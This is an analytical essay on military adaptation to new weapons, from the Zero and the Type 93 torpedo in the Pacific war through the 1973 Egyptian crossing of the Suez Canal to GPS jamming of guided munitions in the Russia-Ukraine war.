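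Thach, who commanded a fighter squadron at San Diego, did believe the reports, and he began working on an answer before Pearl Harbor. Parsons (1993), in *Naval Aviation in WW II*, links his work to an intelligence bulletin of September 22, 1941. Thach remembered reading a report from China that spring and devising his answer over the summer. The two accounts may be compatible, since Parsons writes that the bulletin confirmed earlier reports.

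Thach describes his method in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Butch O'Hare and the Thach Weave* (1992). Each night he moved matches around his dining table to represent aircraft. He first replaced the usual group of three with pairs, because the two wingmen in a group of three got in each other's way in a tight turn. Two pairs then flew side by side, separated by the width of their tightest turn, and each pair watched the sky behind the other.

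When an enemy closed in behind the left-hand pair, the right-hand pair turned sharply towards them. This signalled the left-hand pair to turn in as well, so nobody needed a radio. The sudden turn spoiled the attacking pilot's aim because he had been aiming ahead of his target. If he followed the target round, he flew in front of the right-hand pair's guns.

No American aircraft could imitate a Zero, so Thach tested the manoeuvre by limiting the defenders' power. Edward "Butch" O'Hare led four fighters at full power against Thach's four, which never went above half throttle. O'Hare reported that he could not attack without one of the slower fighters pointing its nose at him. He knew what the defenders would do, but the timing of their turns still surprised him. The manoeuvre could therefore keep working after the Japanese had seen it.

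At Midway, Thach wanted eight fighters but got six. Brainard Macomber, who led the second pair, had joined the squadron only days before and had never practised the weave. The officer who might have taught him had died in an accident on the carrier's deck. Macomber's radio was also not working, so Thach told his own wingman to move out and act as the second pair, and the two began to weave. Five of the six pilots survived the fight against what Thach estimated to be 20 Zeros.

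That evening he wrote that any success against the Zero was not "due to the performance of the airplane we fly", the Grumman Wildcat. He credited poor Japanese shooting, mistakes by some Japanese pilots, and better American shooting and teamwork. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Tactical Lessons* (2013) compares this with the view of another squadron commander, James Flatley, who had fought at Coral Sea. Flatley thought the Wildcat was more than a match for the enemy if pilots used it properly, and praised its guns, strength and protected fuel tanks. The two men agreed on the tactics, though, and Flatley gave the Thach weave its name.

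Thach soon wrote the manoeuvre into the navy's manual, and Marine pilots used it over Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, later that summer. Parsons quotes the Japanese ace Saburo Sakai, who said his commander easily got behind a Wildcat there, but its partner came at him from the side before he could fire, and he had to dive away.

American carrier fighters first met Zeros at Coral Sea in May. They had a tested countermeasure within a month and had spread it widely within about four months. As with the Foxer noisemaker, this short adaptation time doesn't include the work done before the first encounter.

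Lane (2011), in *Debunking the myth*, gives the weave less credit. He thinks nothing worked better than the old rule of staying in formation and attacking with more height or speed. Claire Chennault, who led American volunteer pilots in China, had taught his men to dive on Japanese fighters and keep going. The weave was most useful to pilots who had lost their advantage in height or speed, or who had to stay with slow bombers and could not dive away.

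### The 12-to-1 claim

Popular histories often give the early Zero a kill ratio of 12 to 1, or 12 enemy aircraft shot down for each Zero lost. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *#PlatformsMatter* (2014) repeats this figure, and Lane puts the ratio higher. Neither gives a source for its figure or identifies the battles it covers.

Claims about losses in individual battles are not reliable enough to use as evidence. On September 13, 1940, 13 Zeros fought 27 Chinese fighters over Chongqing. According to many accounts, the Zeros destroyed all 27, but Lane notes that other accounts put the Chinese losses at 13. Accounts of the Japanese raids on Ceylon in April 1942 disagree even more. According to a Japanese account, the Zeros shot down 27 British aircraft and lost one. According to another history, the British lost 30 fighters and the Japanese lost 33 fighters and bombers.

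In *The First Team*, the historian John Lundstrom compared American and Japanese records of the carrier battles and found that Zeros and Wildcats shot each other down in roughly equal numbers at Coral Sea and Midway. The Zero's earlier opponents included badly trained pilots in obsolete aircraft, so the 12-to-1 ratio from those fights, even if correct, does not show how well it did against American carrier squadrons before they adapted. The two ratios therefore cannot be used to measure how much the Zero's advantage shrank over those six months.

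### The Akutan Zero

On the day of the main battle at Midway, Japanese aircraft also raided Dutch Harbor, in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Gunfire hit a Zero flown by Tadayoshi Koga, who tried to land in a field on nearby Akutan Island. The field was a bog, and the aircraft flipped over. Koga died, but the Zero was almost intact when an American patrol plane found it on July 10.

Mechanics in San Diego had the captured Zero flying by September 20. Over the next few weeks, the test pilot Eddie Sanders found that it rolled slowly above about 200 knots, especially to the right, and that its engine cut out if the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. An American with a Zero behind him could therefore escape by diving steeply and rolling right.

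Some of those involved thought this discovery was decisive. Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese naval air officer, later called the loss of the aircraft no less serious than the defeat at Midway. William Leonard, who had flown Wildcats in both carrier battles, told an interviewer he knew of no other captured machine that had "unlocked so many secrets at a time when the need was so great".

Lundstrom objects that American pilots had fought the Zero at Coral Sea, Midway and Guadalcanal without any test reports, and had quickly told one another how it behaved. In October 1942 another test pilot, Frederick Trapnell, reported that the captured aircraft was just as intelligence had led people to expect. According to Lane, Chennault had already recommended the same dive and roll to the right.

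The dates support Lundstrom, since the weave was a year old when Sanders first flew the Zero. *#PlatformsMatter* also connects the tests with changes to two new American fighters, the Hellcat and the Corsair, but the tests came too late to affect the basic design of either. The Hellcat first flew on June 26, two weeks before anyone found Koga's aircraft, and the first production Corsair also flew in June.

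The captured Zero was probably more useful for teaching known tactics than for discovering new ones. Parsons describes how Leonard and Flatley got permission to fly it against squadrons that were about to leave for the Pacific. Pilots could see what a Zero could do before they fought one, although only a small share of them could train against a single aircraft.

### The Type 93 torpedo

Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried the Type 93 torpedo, which ran on oxygen and left almost no wake. Severini and Biddle (2026) give its range as 22,000 yards (20 kilometres) at 50 knots, or twice that at 36 knots. The American Mark 15 could reach 6,000 yards at 46 knots or 15,000 at 26, and it often ran too deep or failed to explode.

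The Type 93 torpedo, which was 24 inches wide, had been in service since 1935. When American attachés visited the main Japanese torpedo school in March 1937, their hosts denied working on torpedoes without wakes and said that anything wider than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for a destroyer. In 1940 the American naval attaché urged Washington to take rumours of a 24-inch torpedo seriously. Pyke reports that the Office of Naval Intelligence did not acknowledge the torpedo until April 1943.

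By then the torpedo had been sinking Allied ships for more than a year. It sank two Dutch cruisers at night in the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, but Severini and Biddle note that Allied accounts wrongly blamed mines or submarines. In later battles around Guadalcanal, American ships often held a steady course while firing their guns because their captains thought they were out of torpedo range.

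On November 30, 1942, an American force surprised eight Japanese destroyers at Tassafaronga, off Guadalcanal, but the destroyers hit four American cruisers with torpedoes and sank one. The American admiral doubted that the destroyers had done it and suspected submarines, because he reasoned that torpedoes like his own could not have travelled so far in the time. In July 1943, American squadrons lost another cruiser and a destroyer to Japanese Type 93 torpedoes in two battles a week apart. The Americans had recovered a Type 93 intact early that year, but news of what it could do was slow to reach commanders at sea.

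Torpedoes hit several Allied ships in the defeat at Savo Island in August 1942, but Severini and Biddle attribute the loss of all four cruisers to gunfire, so the battle is a weaker example than it may seem.

Pilots could learn about the Zero much more easily than sailors could learn about the Type 93 torpedo. Pilots fought the Zero in daylight, saw it turn and climb, and could compare notes afterward. The Type 93 came at night and destroyed itself when it hit. Even at 50 knots it took about six minutes to cover 10,000 yards, and by then the ship that had fired it might have turned away. Many of the sailors best placed to describe the attack were dead. Officers could also plausibly blame mines or submarines, especially if they judged Japanese torpedoes by their own.

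The Americans had far fewer naval battles than air fights to learn from, and they drew the wrong lesson from some of those battles. In October 1942 Rear Admiral Norman Scott won a night battle off Cape Esperance, on Guadalcanal. *Cape Esperance*, an article in the journal *Saber and Scroll*, argues that the navy misunderstood this success and kept copying Scott's tactics until the third quarter of 1943, which contributed to the loss of more than a dozen ships.

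The Americans finally countered the Type 93 by using radar to attack first at night, which did not require a better torpedo. On August 6, 1943, about 17 months after the Battle of the Java Sea, six American destroyers used radar to find four Japanese destroyers in the dark at Vella Gulf in the Solomons. The Americans launched their torpedoes first, turned away to avoid any fired in return, and sank three of the four ships. The Type 93 still outranged any American torpedo, but its range was of little use to a ship that had not yet seen its enemy.

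### Training or equipment?

American ships had radar in most of their earlier defeats. In *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, Mahnken (2011) counts only one American victory among the major battles around Guadalcanal, despite this advantage. Severini and Biddle compare two night battles to try to separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of how crews used it.

| | Savo Island, August 1942 | Cape Saint George, November 1943 |
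|---|---|---|
| Allied ships | 17 | 5 |
| Japanese ships | 8 | 5 |
| Allied advantage in total tonnage | Over 85% | About 26% |
| Allied ships sunk | 4 | 0 |
| Japanese ships sunk | 0 | 3 |

At Savo Island, the Allies had split their ships into three groups and expected an attack either by submarines or after dawn. Two destroyers with radar were on watch outside the sound. Severini and Biddle calculate that skilled operators could have given at least 45 minutes' warning, but the Japanese slipped past undetected. At Cape Saint George, an American squadron with a clear plan detected the Japanese by radar, launched torpedoes and turned away before the torpedoes hit.

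This is good evidence that radar was not enough by itself, but weaker evidence that training accounted for the whole difference, because the equipment had also improved. All five American destroyers at Cape Saint George had a newer radar that only one Allied ship had carried at Savo Island. Its display showed contacts as on a map, so an officer no longer had to work out their positions from a flickering line. The navy had also fixed the Mark 15's worst faults by October 1943. The Americans were lying in wait on a route they expected the Japanese to take, so this time they had the advantage of surprise.

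### American production and Japanese pilot losses

The war's result is weak evidence of how quickly the United States adapted, because it would probably have won a long war even if it had learned slowly. Pyke finds that American intelligence misjudged Japanese weapons and tactics before the war but correctly predicted that Japan could not sustain a war of attrition. Willmott, a naval historian, compares the four American carriers available for Guadalcanal in August 1942 with the 157 that planners in 1943 thought they would need to invade northern and central Japan.

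Japan was also running short of good pilots. About 110 Japanese airmen died at Midway, nearly 150 in the carrier battle off the Santa Cruz Islands that October, and many more in the long air campaign over the Solomons. Lane attributes the shortage to losses at Coral Sea and Midway, but most of the Japanese airmen at Midway survived. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, Japan also increasingly lacked spare parts and fuel. Sakai maintained that a Zero with a good pilot could still compete with the best American fighters, which suggests that part of the Zero's decline had causes other than American tactics.

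The order of events helps separate these causes. Corsairs first fought in February 1943 and Hellcats at the end of August, so better fighters cannot explain how American pilots held their own in 1942. The worst of Japan's pilot losses also came after Midway. Thach's fight on June 4 is therefore unusually good evidence for tactics, but it involved only six Wildcats, and many of the Zeros were busy with the torpedo planes. After the battle, Nimitz raised each carrier's fighter strength from 27 to 36, so later squadrons benefited from more aircraft as well as better tactics.

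A comparison from Burma supports the same conclusion as Thach's report. Chennault's pilots at Rangoon dived away from Japanese fighters that could outturn them, while British pilots at the same airfield faced a court-martial for doing so. Parsons writes that the British suffered far greater losses. But the two groups flew different aircraft, and their opponents were mostly Japanese army fighters rather than Zeros.

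A better test would use both sides' loss records from Guadalcanal in the autumn of 1942, when all the American carrier-type fighters there were still Wildcats. It would compare squadrons that used the weave with squadrons that did not, in fights against the same Japanese units with similar numbers and altitude. Japanese pilots' flying hours would show how much of any improvement came from facing less experienced opponents. Mock fights against the captured Zero, with the two pilots swapping aircraft between rounds, could measure how much the aircraft contributed.

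## Case history: the Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973

Some American officers misjudged the Zero because they did not believe Japan could build such an aircraft. In 1973 Israel knew about most of Egypt's weapons and had watched its army rehearse a crossing of the Suez Canal, but it did not believe Egypt would attack. On the afternoon of October 6, Egyptian infantry crossed the canal in rubber boats while Syria attacked Israel from the north. Over the next three days the Egyptians repelled Israeli tank and air attacks.

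### A plan for a short advance

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Its air force destroyed some 300 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and its tanks then crossed the desert with little help from infantry. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history written for the US Army, explains that Israel kept investing in what had worked. By 1973 the air force took more than half of the defence budget. The armoured brigades had little artillery and few well-trained infantry, because commanders expected aircraft to provide fire support.

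Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted a limited war that would shake Israeli confidence and draw the United States into negotiations. He did not expect to defeat Israel, and he told his generals in 1971 that holding "even ten centimeters" of Sinai would help him greatly. His war minister saw no political gain in a limited war and wanted more time to build an army that could win a decisive battle. Sadat dismissed him in October 1972.

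The Egyptian air force was no match for Israel's, so the army planned to fight under a belt of missiles and guns along the canal. The belt had about 60 SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missile units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. Gawrych estimates that it covered about 20 kilometres of Sinai. The army therefore planned to stop 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the canal, although the mountain passes that controlled the peninsula were more than 50 kilometres away.

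The first Egyptian troops across the canal carried two kinds of antitank weapon. The RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket, was effective to about 300 metres. The Sagger, a missile that its gunner steered by wire, could hit tanks much farther away. Sagger crews would open fire at long range, and the men with RPG-7s would take over when the tanks came too close for the missile. Egypt wanted Israel to attack the troops' positions, and one Egyptian brigadier called tanks that broke into a deep defence "a rich meal for starved men".

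### What Israel already knew

Little of this was secret. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), the air-defence belt was essentially completed in early 1971. The main later addition was the SA-6, a mobile missile that Egypt received in 1972 and 1973 and moved close to the canal before the war. Israel had electronic countermeasures against the SA-2 and SA-3, but none against the SA-6. Israel was also familiar with guided antitank missiles. It had owned the French SS-11, but had apparently retired it before the war.

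Israel had also seen how Egypt meant to cross, because Egyptian troops practised in full view of Israeli posts on the canal. In December 1971 the Israelis watched them use water hoses to cut through a copy of the sand wall on the Israeli bank, but did not conclude that they would do this in a real attack. In 1973 the hoses opened gaps in most of the wall in two or three hours. Israeli planners had expected this to take six to eight.

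The date of the attack was the larger surprise. Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not start a major war until it could challenge Israel's air force, and it promised 48 hours' warning of any attack. In May 1973 the government called up some reservists, at great expense, even though military intelligence had said war was unlikely. No attack came, so senior officers were less inclined to question the same assurances that autumn. Egypt disguised its final preparations as an annual exercise and told its platoon commanders about the war only six hours before it began.

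Israel's leaders received a definite warning at about 4:30 on the morning of October 6, but it put the attack at 6 p.m., four hours after the actual start. The commander in Sinai had orders to avoid any provocation and did not send more tanks forward until minutes before the attack. Only about a third of his tanks were near the canal when five Egyptian divisions crossed along its whole length. The Egyptians made no main attack, and Israeli commanders lost hours looking for one.

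By dawn on October 7, Egypt had about 50,000 soldiers and 400 tanks across the canal, and 280 of its men had been killed. Its army's studies had predicted 17,000 casualties. That prediction included the wounded and may have been too pessimistic, but the difference still suggests that surprise saved Egypt thousands of casualties on the first day.

### The first three days

A CIA study reports that Israel had 293 tanks in Sinai on October 6 and that about half were out of action within 36 hours. Elsewhere it gives 250 tanks, with 150 to 160 out of action within 24 hours. Many of these tanks were only damaged, and repair crews returned them to service within hours or days.

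Israeli habits made the Egyptian ambushes more effective. Fewer than 600 Israeli soldiers, in garrisons of 10 to 20 men, held the small forts on the canal bank. Israeli doctrine forbade leaving men behind, so tanks kept driving forward to rescue the garrisons without infantry support. The Egyptian command had expected this and placed missile teams along the tanks' routes. When Israeli commanders ordered the garrisons to leave on October 7, Egyptian troops had already surrounded the forts.

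On October 8 Israel counterattacked with a reserve armoured division under Avraham Adan. The division had almost no artillery, most of the air force was busy over Syria, and Adan's battalions went into action one or two at a time. In each of two charges towards the canal, a battalion of about 25 tanks lost 18 within minutes. The division began the day with 183 tanks and ended it with about 100. The next day another division, under Ariel Sharon, lost about 50 more in attacks that his superiors had not wanted.

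### Replies to the Sagger

The missile took 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, which gave its target time to react. Israeli crews began using one tank in each formation as a lookout. When its crew saw a launch, they warned the other crews, who often had time to take cover. Tanks also fired at the launch point to make the gunner flinch or lose control of the missile. Some crews fired at any place that might hide a launcher, but this wasted ammunition.

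The best answer to the missile crews was to send infantry with the tanks. The infantry attacked the crews while the tanks fought enemy tanks and gave the infantry covering fire. Israel's mechanised infantry had prepared to follow fast-moving tanks and had not trained for this role, and it suffered extra casualties when it had to fight on foot.

Egyptian gunners could partly counter these replies by steering the missile from a short distance from the launcher, so that fire aimed at the launcher missed them. But the cable on the portable version was only about 10 metres long. Vehicles carried cables of up to 80 metres, but their crews used them less often.

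According to the CIA, Israel had reduced the threat from antitank weapons to "manageable proportions" within four or five days. That is one of the shortest times any army took to adapt to a method in these campaigns. American troops in Tunisia had taken five weeks to recover from Sidi Bou Zid.

But the estimate combines the effects of two changes. Israeli crews learned to fight missile teams, and their commanders stopped ordering attacks on those teams. From October 10 the Israeli army in Sinai mostly waited for Egyptian tanks to advance and fired on them at long range, where Israeli gunners were better. Sagger crews destroy few tanks when nobody attacks them, however effective the missile is.

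The new tactics had also not reached every unit. On the night of October 15, an Israeli armoured brigade without enough infantry drove into dug-in Egyptian troops at an abandoned agricultural station the Israelis called the Chinese Farm. *Crossing under Fire* (Jennings 2023) reports that 70 of the brigade's 97 tanks were damaged or destroyed. The CIA puts Israeli losses in the battle at 50 to 60 tanks. Faulty intelligence contributed to the disaster, and Egyptian tanks did much of the damage, but the brigade also repeated a mistake that had led to heavy Israeli losses a week earlier.

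### What destroyed the Israeli tanks

After the war, many accounts credited the Sagger and the RPG-7 with most of Israel's tank losses, and some observers thought the tank was obsolete. The CIA found that enemy tanks had caused at least 75 percent of the losses. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Saggers had definitely destroyed only 8. They might have destroyed another 29, but these had several serious hits or damage that investigators could not trace to one weapon.

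The sample probably understates the missile's effect. It leaves out the Israeli tanks in Egyptian hands, many of which had been lost in the early ambushes, and every tank that Israel repaired. The figures also cover both fronts, and the Syrians used far fewer antitank missiles than the Egyptians. The CIA mentions only one occasion on the Syrian front when such missiles had a significant effect, and even then they stopped one Israeli brigade only until the next passed through it.

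The CIA also concluded that antitank missiles were the main cause of Israeli losses in Sinai during the first two or three days. This is compatible with the 75 percent figure if missiles destroyed many tanks at first and few later. In that case, the missile's exaggerated reputation comes from treating those first days as typical. Measuring how much less effective the Sagger itself became would require knowing the date and cause of each tank loss, whether the tank was attacking, and whether it had infantry with it. The CIA doubted that even Israel had kept such records.

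### October 14 and the Israeli crossing

By October 10 Israel had driven the Syrians off the Golan Heights, and the next day it advanced into Syria. The Syrian president, Hafiz al-Asad, asked Egypt to attack towards the Sinai passes to relieve the pressure. Sadat ordered the attack on October 12 over the objections of his chief of staff and both army commanders, who did not want to leave the protection of the missile belt. The CIA could not tell in 1975 whether Asad's request was the reason, but Gawrych, using later Egyptian accounts, concludes that it was.

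One mechanised and four armoured Egyptian brigades attacked early on October 14, across open ground and with the sun in their eyes. The infantry divisions that had won the first battles stayed in their positions. Israeli tanks were waiting on good ground. Egypt lost about 200 tanks that day by the CIA's account and more than 250 by Jennings's. Gawrych puts the loss at about 250, compared with only 240 in all the earlier fighting.

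Gawrych writes that Israel had some newly arrived American TOW antitank missiles that day, but the CIA says they came too late for the war proper. They can't have mattered much in the centre, where the Egyptian 21st Armoured Division lost 118 tanks, almost all of them to tank fire.

This defeat is poor evidence that Israel had learned to counter the Egyptian method, because Egypt had stopped using it. The method needed infantry in prepared positions, under cover of the air defences, facing an enemy willing to attack, and Sadat's order gave up all three.

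The attack also left Egypt exposed. It had moved its two reserve armoured divisions across the canal, so only five scattered infantry brigades and some artillery and security troops guarded the west bank. Israeli scouts had found an undefended gap between the two Egyptian armies, just north of the Great Bitter Lake. Sharon had prepared a crossing there years before, when he commanded in Sinai, by marking a section of the sand wall that Israeli engineers had deliberately built weak.

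Egypt surprised Israel at the Suez Canal on October 6 and was itself surprised there less than ten days later. Israeli paratroopers crossed in rubber boats in the early hours of October 16, and rafts brought over the first tanks after daybreak. The tanks split into small groups and spread out. Egyptian commanders may have mistaken reports of many groups for repeated sightings of one or two, since Cairo radio was still claiming on October 18 that only seven tanks had crossed. By then a second Israeli division was on the west bank.

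Israel's own crossing of the canal nearly failed. The fight for the access road at the Chinese Farm went on for more than a day, and the heavy bridge broke down on its way to the canal. Egyptian shells and bombs killed dozens of engineers at the crossing site. But by October 24, Israel had 15,000 to 20,000 men and some 500 tanks west of the canal and had cut off the Egyptian Third Army. Its troops had been only about halfway to the city of Suez at the first ceasefire, on October 22, and they completed the encirclement afterward.

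### Why Israeli aircraft losses fell

Through October 9, Israel lost 32 aircraft in 1,897 sorties (flights by single aircraft) on the Egyptian front, a loss rate of 1.69 percent. For the rest of the war the rate was 0.29 percent, nearly six times lower. The drop looks like a clear case of a weapon losing its effect as pilots learned to evade it.

| Israeli aircraft | Lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
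| Egyptian front, October 6–9 | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69% |
| Egyptian front, October 10–24 | 19 | About 6,500 | 0.29% |
| Egyptian front, whole war | 51 | About 8,400 | 0.61% |
| Syrian front, whole war | 51 | About 2,800 | 1.8% |
| F-4 strikes on the Egyptian front, six days of raids, October 14–20 | 7 | 449 | 1.56% |

The fall happened mainly because the air force changed its targets. In the first four days its pilots tried to destroy the bridges, where Egypt had placed some of its heaviest defences. Egyptian engineers replaced damaged sections within hours, and on October 10 Israel gave up the attempt. Most later strikes were along the front line or deep inside Egypt, beyond the main belt.

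A change of targets can lower the average loss rate even if the defences remain just as dangerous. Suppose a sortie near the bridges always has a 1.7 percent risk of loss and a sortie elsewhere has a 0.1 percent risk. If the share of sorties flown near the bridges drops from all of them to one in eight, the average loss rate falls from 1.7 percent to 0.3 percent, even if the pilots have learned nothing about avoiding the defences.

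The later raids support this explanation. Israel sent large numbers of aircraft into the defended area on six days between October 14 and 20. The F-4, its main aircraft for attacking missile sites, had a loss rate of 1.56 percent in these strikes, almost as high as the rate for all aircraft in the first four days. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes patrols as well as strikes. Losses also varied greatly from day to day. Israel lost six aircraft in 263 strike sorties on October 18 and none in 357 the next day.

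The Syrian front is further evidence. Syria had fewer weapons than Egypt, of the same types, but the Israeli loss rate there was three times as high. Syrian tanks were close to Israeli towns in the first days, so pilots had to fly into the defences whatever the risk. The exact rates are uncertain because they rely on CIA estimates of how many patrols Israel flew on each front, but a different estimate would not change the pattern much.

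Loss rates are also a poor measure of what the belt achieved, since its purpose was to protect the Egyptian army. On the first day of the 1967 war, when Egypt's air defences were far weaker, Israel had lost aircraft on 3.9 percent of its sorties and still destroyed its enemy. In 1973 Israeli pilots found they could survive by staying above 10,000 feet (3,000 metres), where the guns couldn't reach them and they had time to dodge an SA-6, but their bombs often missed from that height. They almost never used napalm or machine guns against troops, because both required a long, low approach, and Egyptian convoys sat in traffic jams near the bridges without being attacked. The missiles shot down fewer aircraft after October 9 partly because they were already keeping Israeli pilots away.

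Israel broke this protection with tanks on the west bank, which raided missile and radar sites from October 16. Jennings describes how the raids opened a gap for aircraft to attack through. Egypt later pulled its SA-6s back to defend the area around Cairo. Israeli air activity peaked between October 18 and 22, and in the last days of the war small ground units could pin down Egyptian troops and call in aircraft to bomb them.

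Israeli air support began to recover in some places about ten days after the first Egyptian attack. The CIA notes that missile sites were unusually sparse opposite the Israeli crossing, which made this easier. On the east bank, guns and the remaining missiles still gave the Third Army some cover, and it ended the war with around 200 working tanks.

### The Styx missile at sea

The Soviet-made Styx missile lost all its effect between 1967 and 1973. In 1967 Egyptian boats fired four at the Israeli destroyer *Elath* and sank it with three hits. In 1973 the Egyptian and Syrian navies fired about 50 missiles at Israeli boats and hit nothing. Israel sank eight of their missile boats and lost none of its own.

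The Israeli navy spent the six years between the 1967 and 1973 wars preparing for the Styx missile. It built small, fast boats with receivers that detected the missile's search radar. When a missile came near, the crew fired rockets that scattered strips of radar-reflecting material, and turned the boat straight towards the missile to present the smallest possible target. The Arab crews made the missiles easier to evade by firing at maximum range and then fleeing to harbour. India scored hits with eight of the nine Styx missiles it fired against Pakistan in 1971, which suggests that the weapon still worked well against an enemy that had not prepared.

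The army and air force also had six years to adapt, but they had won in 1967 and saw little reason to change, whereas the navy had lost a ship and many of its crew. This fits Luttwak's argument that success provokes a reaction, and also shows that the reaction may be limited to the part of the victim's forces that suffered.

### What Egypt kept

When the fighting stopped, Israel had the military advantage on both fronts. Its troops were about 30 kilometres from Damascus and had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. But Egypt still held most of the ground it had taken east of the canal, and the United States and the Soviet Union had pressed both sides to stop before Israel could destroy the Third Army. Sadat had reckoned before the war that the superpowers might intervene at a useful moment.

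Egypt's lasting gain was political. Before the war, the United States saw no urgent need to negotiate over Sinai, even after Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, thought a long stalemate would make the Arab states more moderate. After the war he mediated between the two sides, and in 1979 Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in which Israel agreed to return the whole peninsula.

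The crossing helped Egypt regain Sinai, but the treaty that returned it also required Egypt to recognise Israel, which Sadat's predecessor had refused to do, and depended on American pressure and a new Israeli government. Syria attacked on the same afternoon with the same advantage of surprise. It tried to retake its lost territory in a single offensive, but within four days it had lost nearly everything it had gained, and Israel kept most of the Golan Heights.

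Gawrych argues that the shock of 1973 changed Israeli attitudes enough to make the treaty possible. This is hard to prove, but Sadat did set out to change those attitudes. In a directive of October 1, 1973, he told his commanders to convince Israel that holding Egyptian land was not worth it, and he did not ask them to defeat its army. Israel learned to cope with the Sagger in about a week and opened a gap in the missile belt in less than two weeks, but by the end of April 1982 it had withdrawn from almost all of Sinai.

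## Measured weapon performance in the Russia-Ukraine war

Israel's rate of aircraft losses fell nearly sixfold during the 1973 war, mainly because its pilots changed targets. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has produced many more such figures, some of them monthly. They show that some Western guided weapons lost most of their accuracy within a year, and that Russian drones and missiles got through more often, years after Russia first used them.

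### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent after six weeks. Patt, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, was arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster.

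In a footnote, Patt credits the example to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) gives the same two percentages but over a much longer period. It dates the 70 percent to the shell's first use in Ukraine and the 6 percent to August 2023, during Ukraine's summer offensive. The United States had sent the shell by September 2022, when The Kyiv Independent's *Bloomberg* (2022) described budget documents that mentioned it. The two measurements are therefore probably about a year apart.

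Ukraine's military command also studied the shell in confidential reports, which American newspapers described in May 2024. According to *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, Online.UA's summary of the New York Times story, researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired near Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023.

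| Account | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Watling and Sylvia | 70% | 6% | First use to August 2023 |
| Ukrainian data, from Online.UA | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |
| Ukrainian data, from The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months from early 2023 |

The gap between 70 and 55 percent may come partly from the dates. The Ukrainian data begin months after the first shells arrived, when Russia may already have been jamming some of them. Counting rules could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose a battery fires 100 shells, observers see 80 of them land, and 56 hit the target. The hit rate is 70 percent of the shells observed but 56 percent of the shells fired. The Ukrainian figures are for confirmed hits, and The Washington Post reports that many shells went unobserved later in the study, when crews were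 firing far fewer shells.

Unobserved shells are unlikely to explain the fall to 6 percent. If the true rate had stayed at 55 percent, observers would have had to miss about eight of every nine hits. Gunners also noticed the change. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, reports that in March 2023 Excalibur shells began falling out of the sky or failing to destroy their targets, and that weeks passed without a successful hit.

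The size of the fall in hit rate, from 55 to 6 percent, is less certain. Online.UA reports that each successful hit cost $300,000 at the start and $1.9 million in August 2023, a little over six times as much. If the price of a shell stayed the same, that fall would have made each hit about nine times as expensive. The 55 percent figure may have been the best result of a short period.

Patt's six weeks could describe how quickly accuracy fell in one place after the jammers arrived. Russia put them around fixed targets such as headquarters, and probably did not deploy them on all three fronts at once. If accuracy collapsed within weeks on each front, but in different months, the average for all three would still decline slowly. But six weeks is wrong as a measure of how long Excalibur worked after its first use, because crews had been firing it since 2022 and were still hitting with about half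 their shells in early 2023.

Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur by the time the United States ceased supplying it in late 2023. Each shot needed special calculations and programming, which took longer than preparing an ordinary shell and had been worthwhile only while Excalibur was accurate.

### How jamming defeats satellite guidance

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. The American GPS satellites are about 20,200 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely weak when they arrive. Based on figures in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a Russian truck-mounted Zhitel jammer's signal could be more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signals at a receiver 30 kilometres away, if nothing stood between the jammer and the receiver.

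Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position and send the weapon to the wrong place. Encryption protects a military receiver against most false signals, but not against noise that keeps it from picking up the true ones. Some receivers can block signals from the direction of a jammer, but a defender can respond by placing several jammers around the target.

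Many GPS-guided weapons also carry an inertial system, which tracks the weapon's own movement and needs no outside signal. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, uses both. RUSI gives its accuracy as 5 metres or better with GPS and about 30 metres without. A bomb that lands 30 metres off target may still wreck a large depot, but it will miss a narrow bridge. Jamming can therefore ruin a weapon's hit rate against small targets while barely affecting it against large ones.

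Jamming also creates problems for Russia. Ukrainian specialists can locate a powerful transmitter from its signal and pass its position to the artillery. Jamming can also disrupt Russia's own radios and satellite navigation.

### Guided weapons that recovered or kept working

Ukraine began dropping JDAMs in February 2023, which surprised Russia, according to the Ukrainian assessments. The Washington Post reported that success rates fell within weeks, with bombs missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. In May the manufacturers delivered a version that resisted jamming better. Russia increased its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but it was above 60 percent for much of the year.

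The JDAM recovered because engineers could change its guidance system without replacing the whole weapon. Excalibur dates from the 1990s, and Ukraine got no comparable improvement while it was still firing the shell. Ukrainian officials told the Post that they had reported the problem to Washington and received no answer. An American official said that fixes for Western weapons sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

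Another American bomb, the small GBU-39, hit its target almost 90 percent of the time. This figure covers less than six months, because Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024. The officials expected weapons that worked well then to become less effective within a year. A ground-launched version of the GBU-39 had already failed, partly because of jamming, so a bomb's record from aircraft may be a poor guide to how well it will work when launched from the ground.

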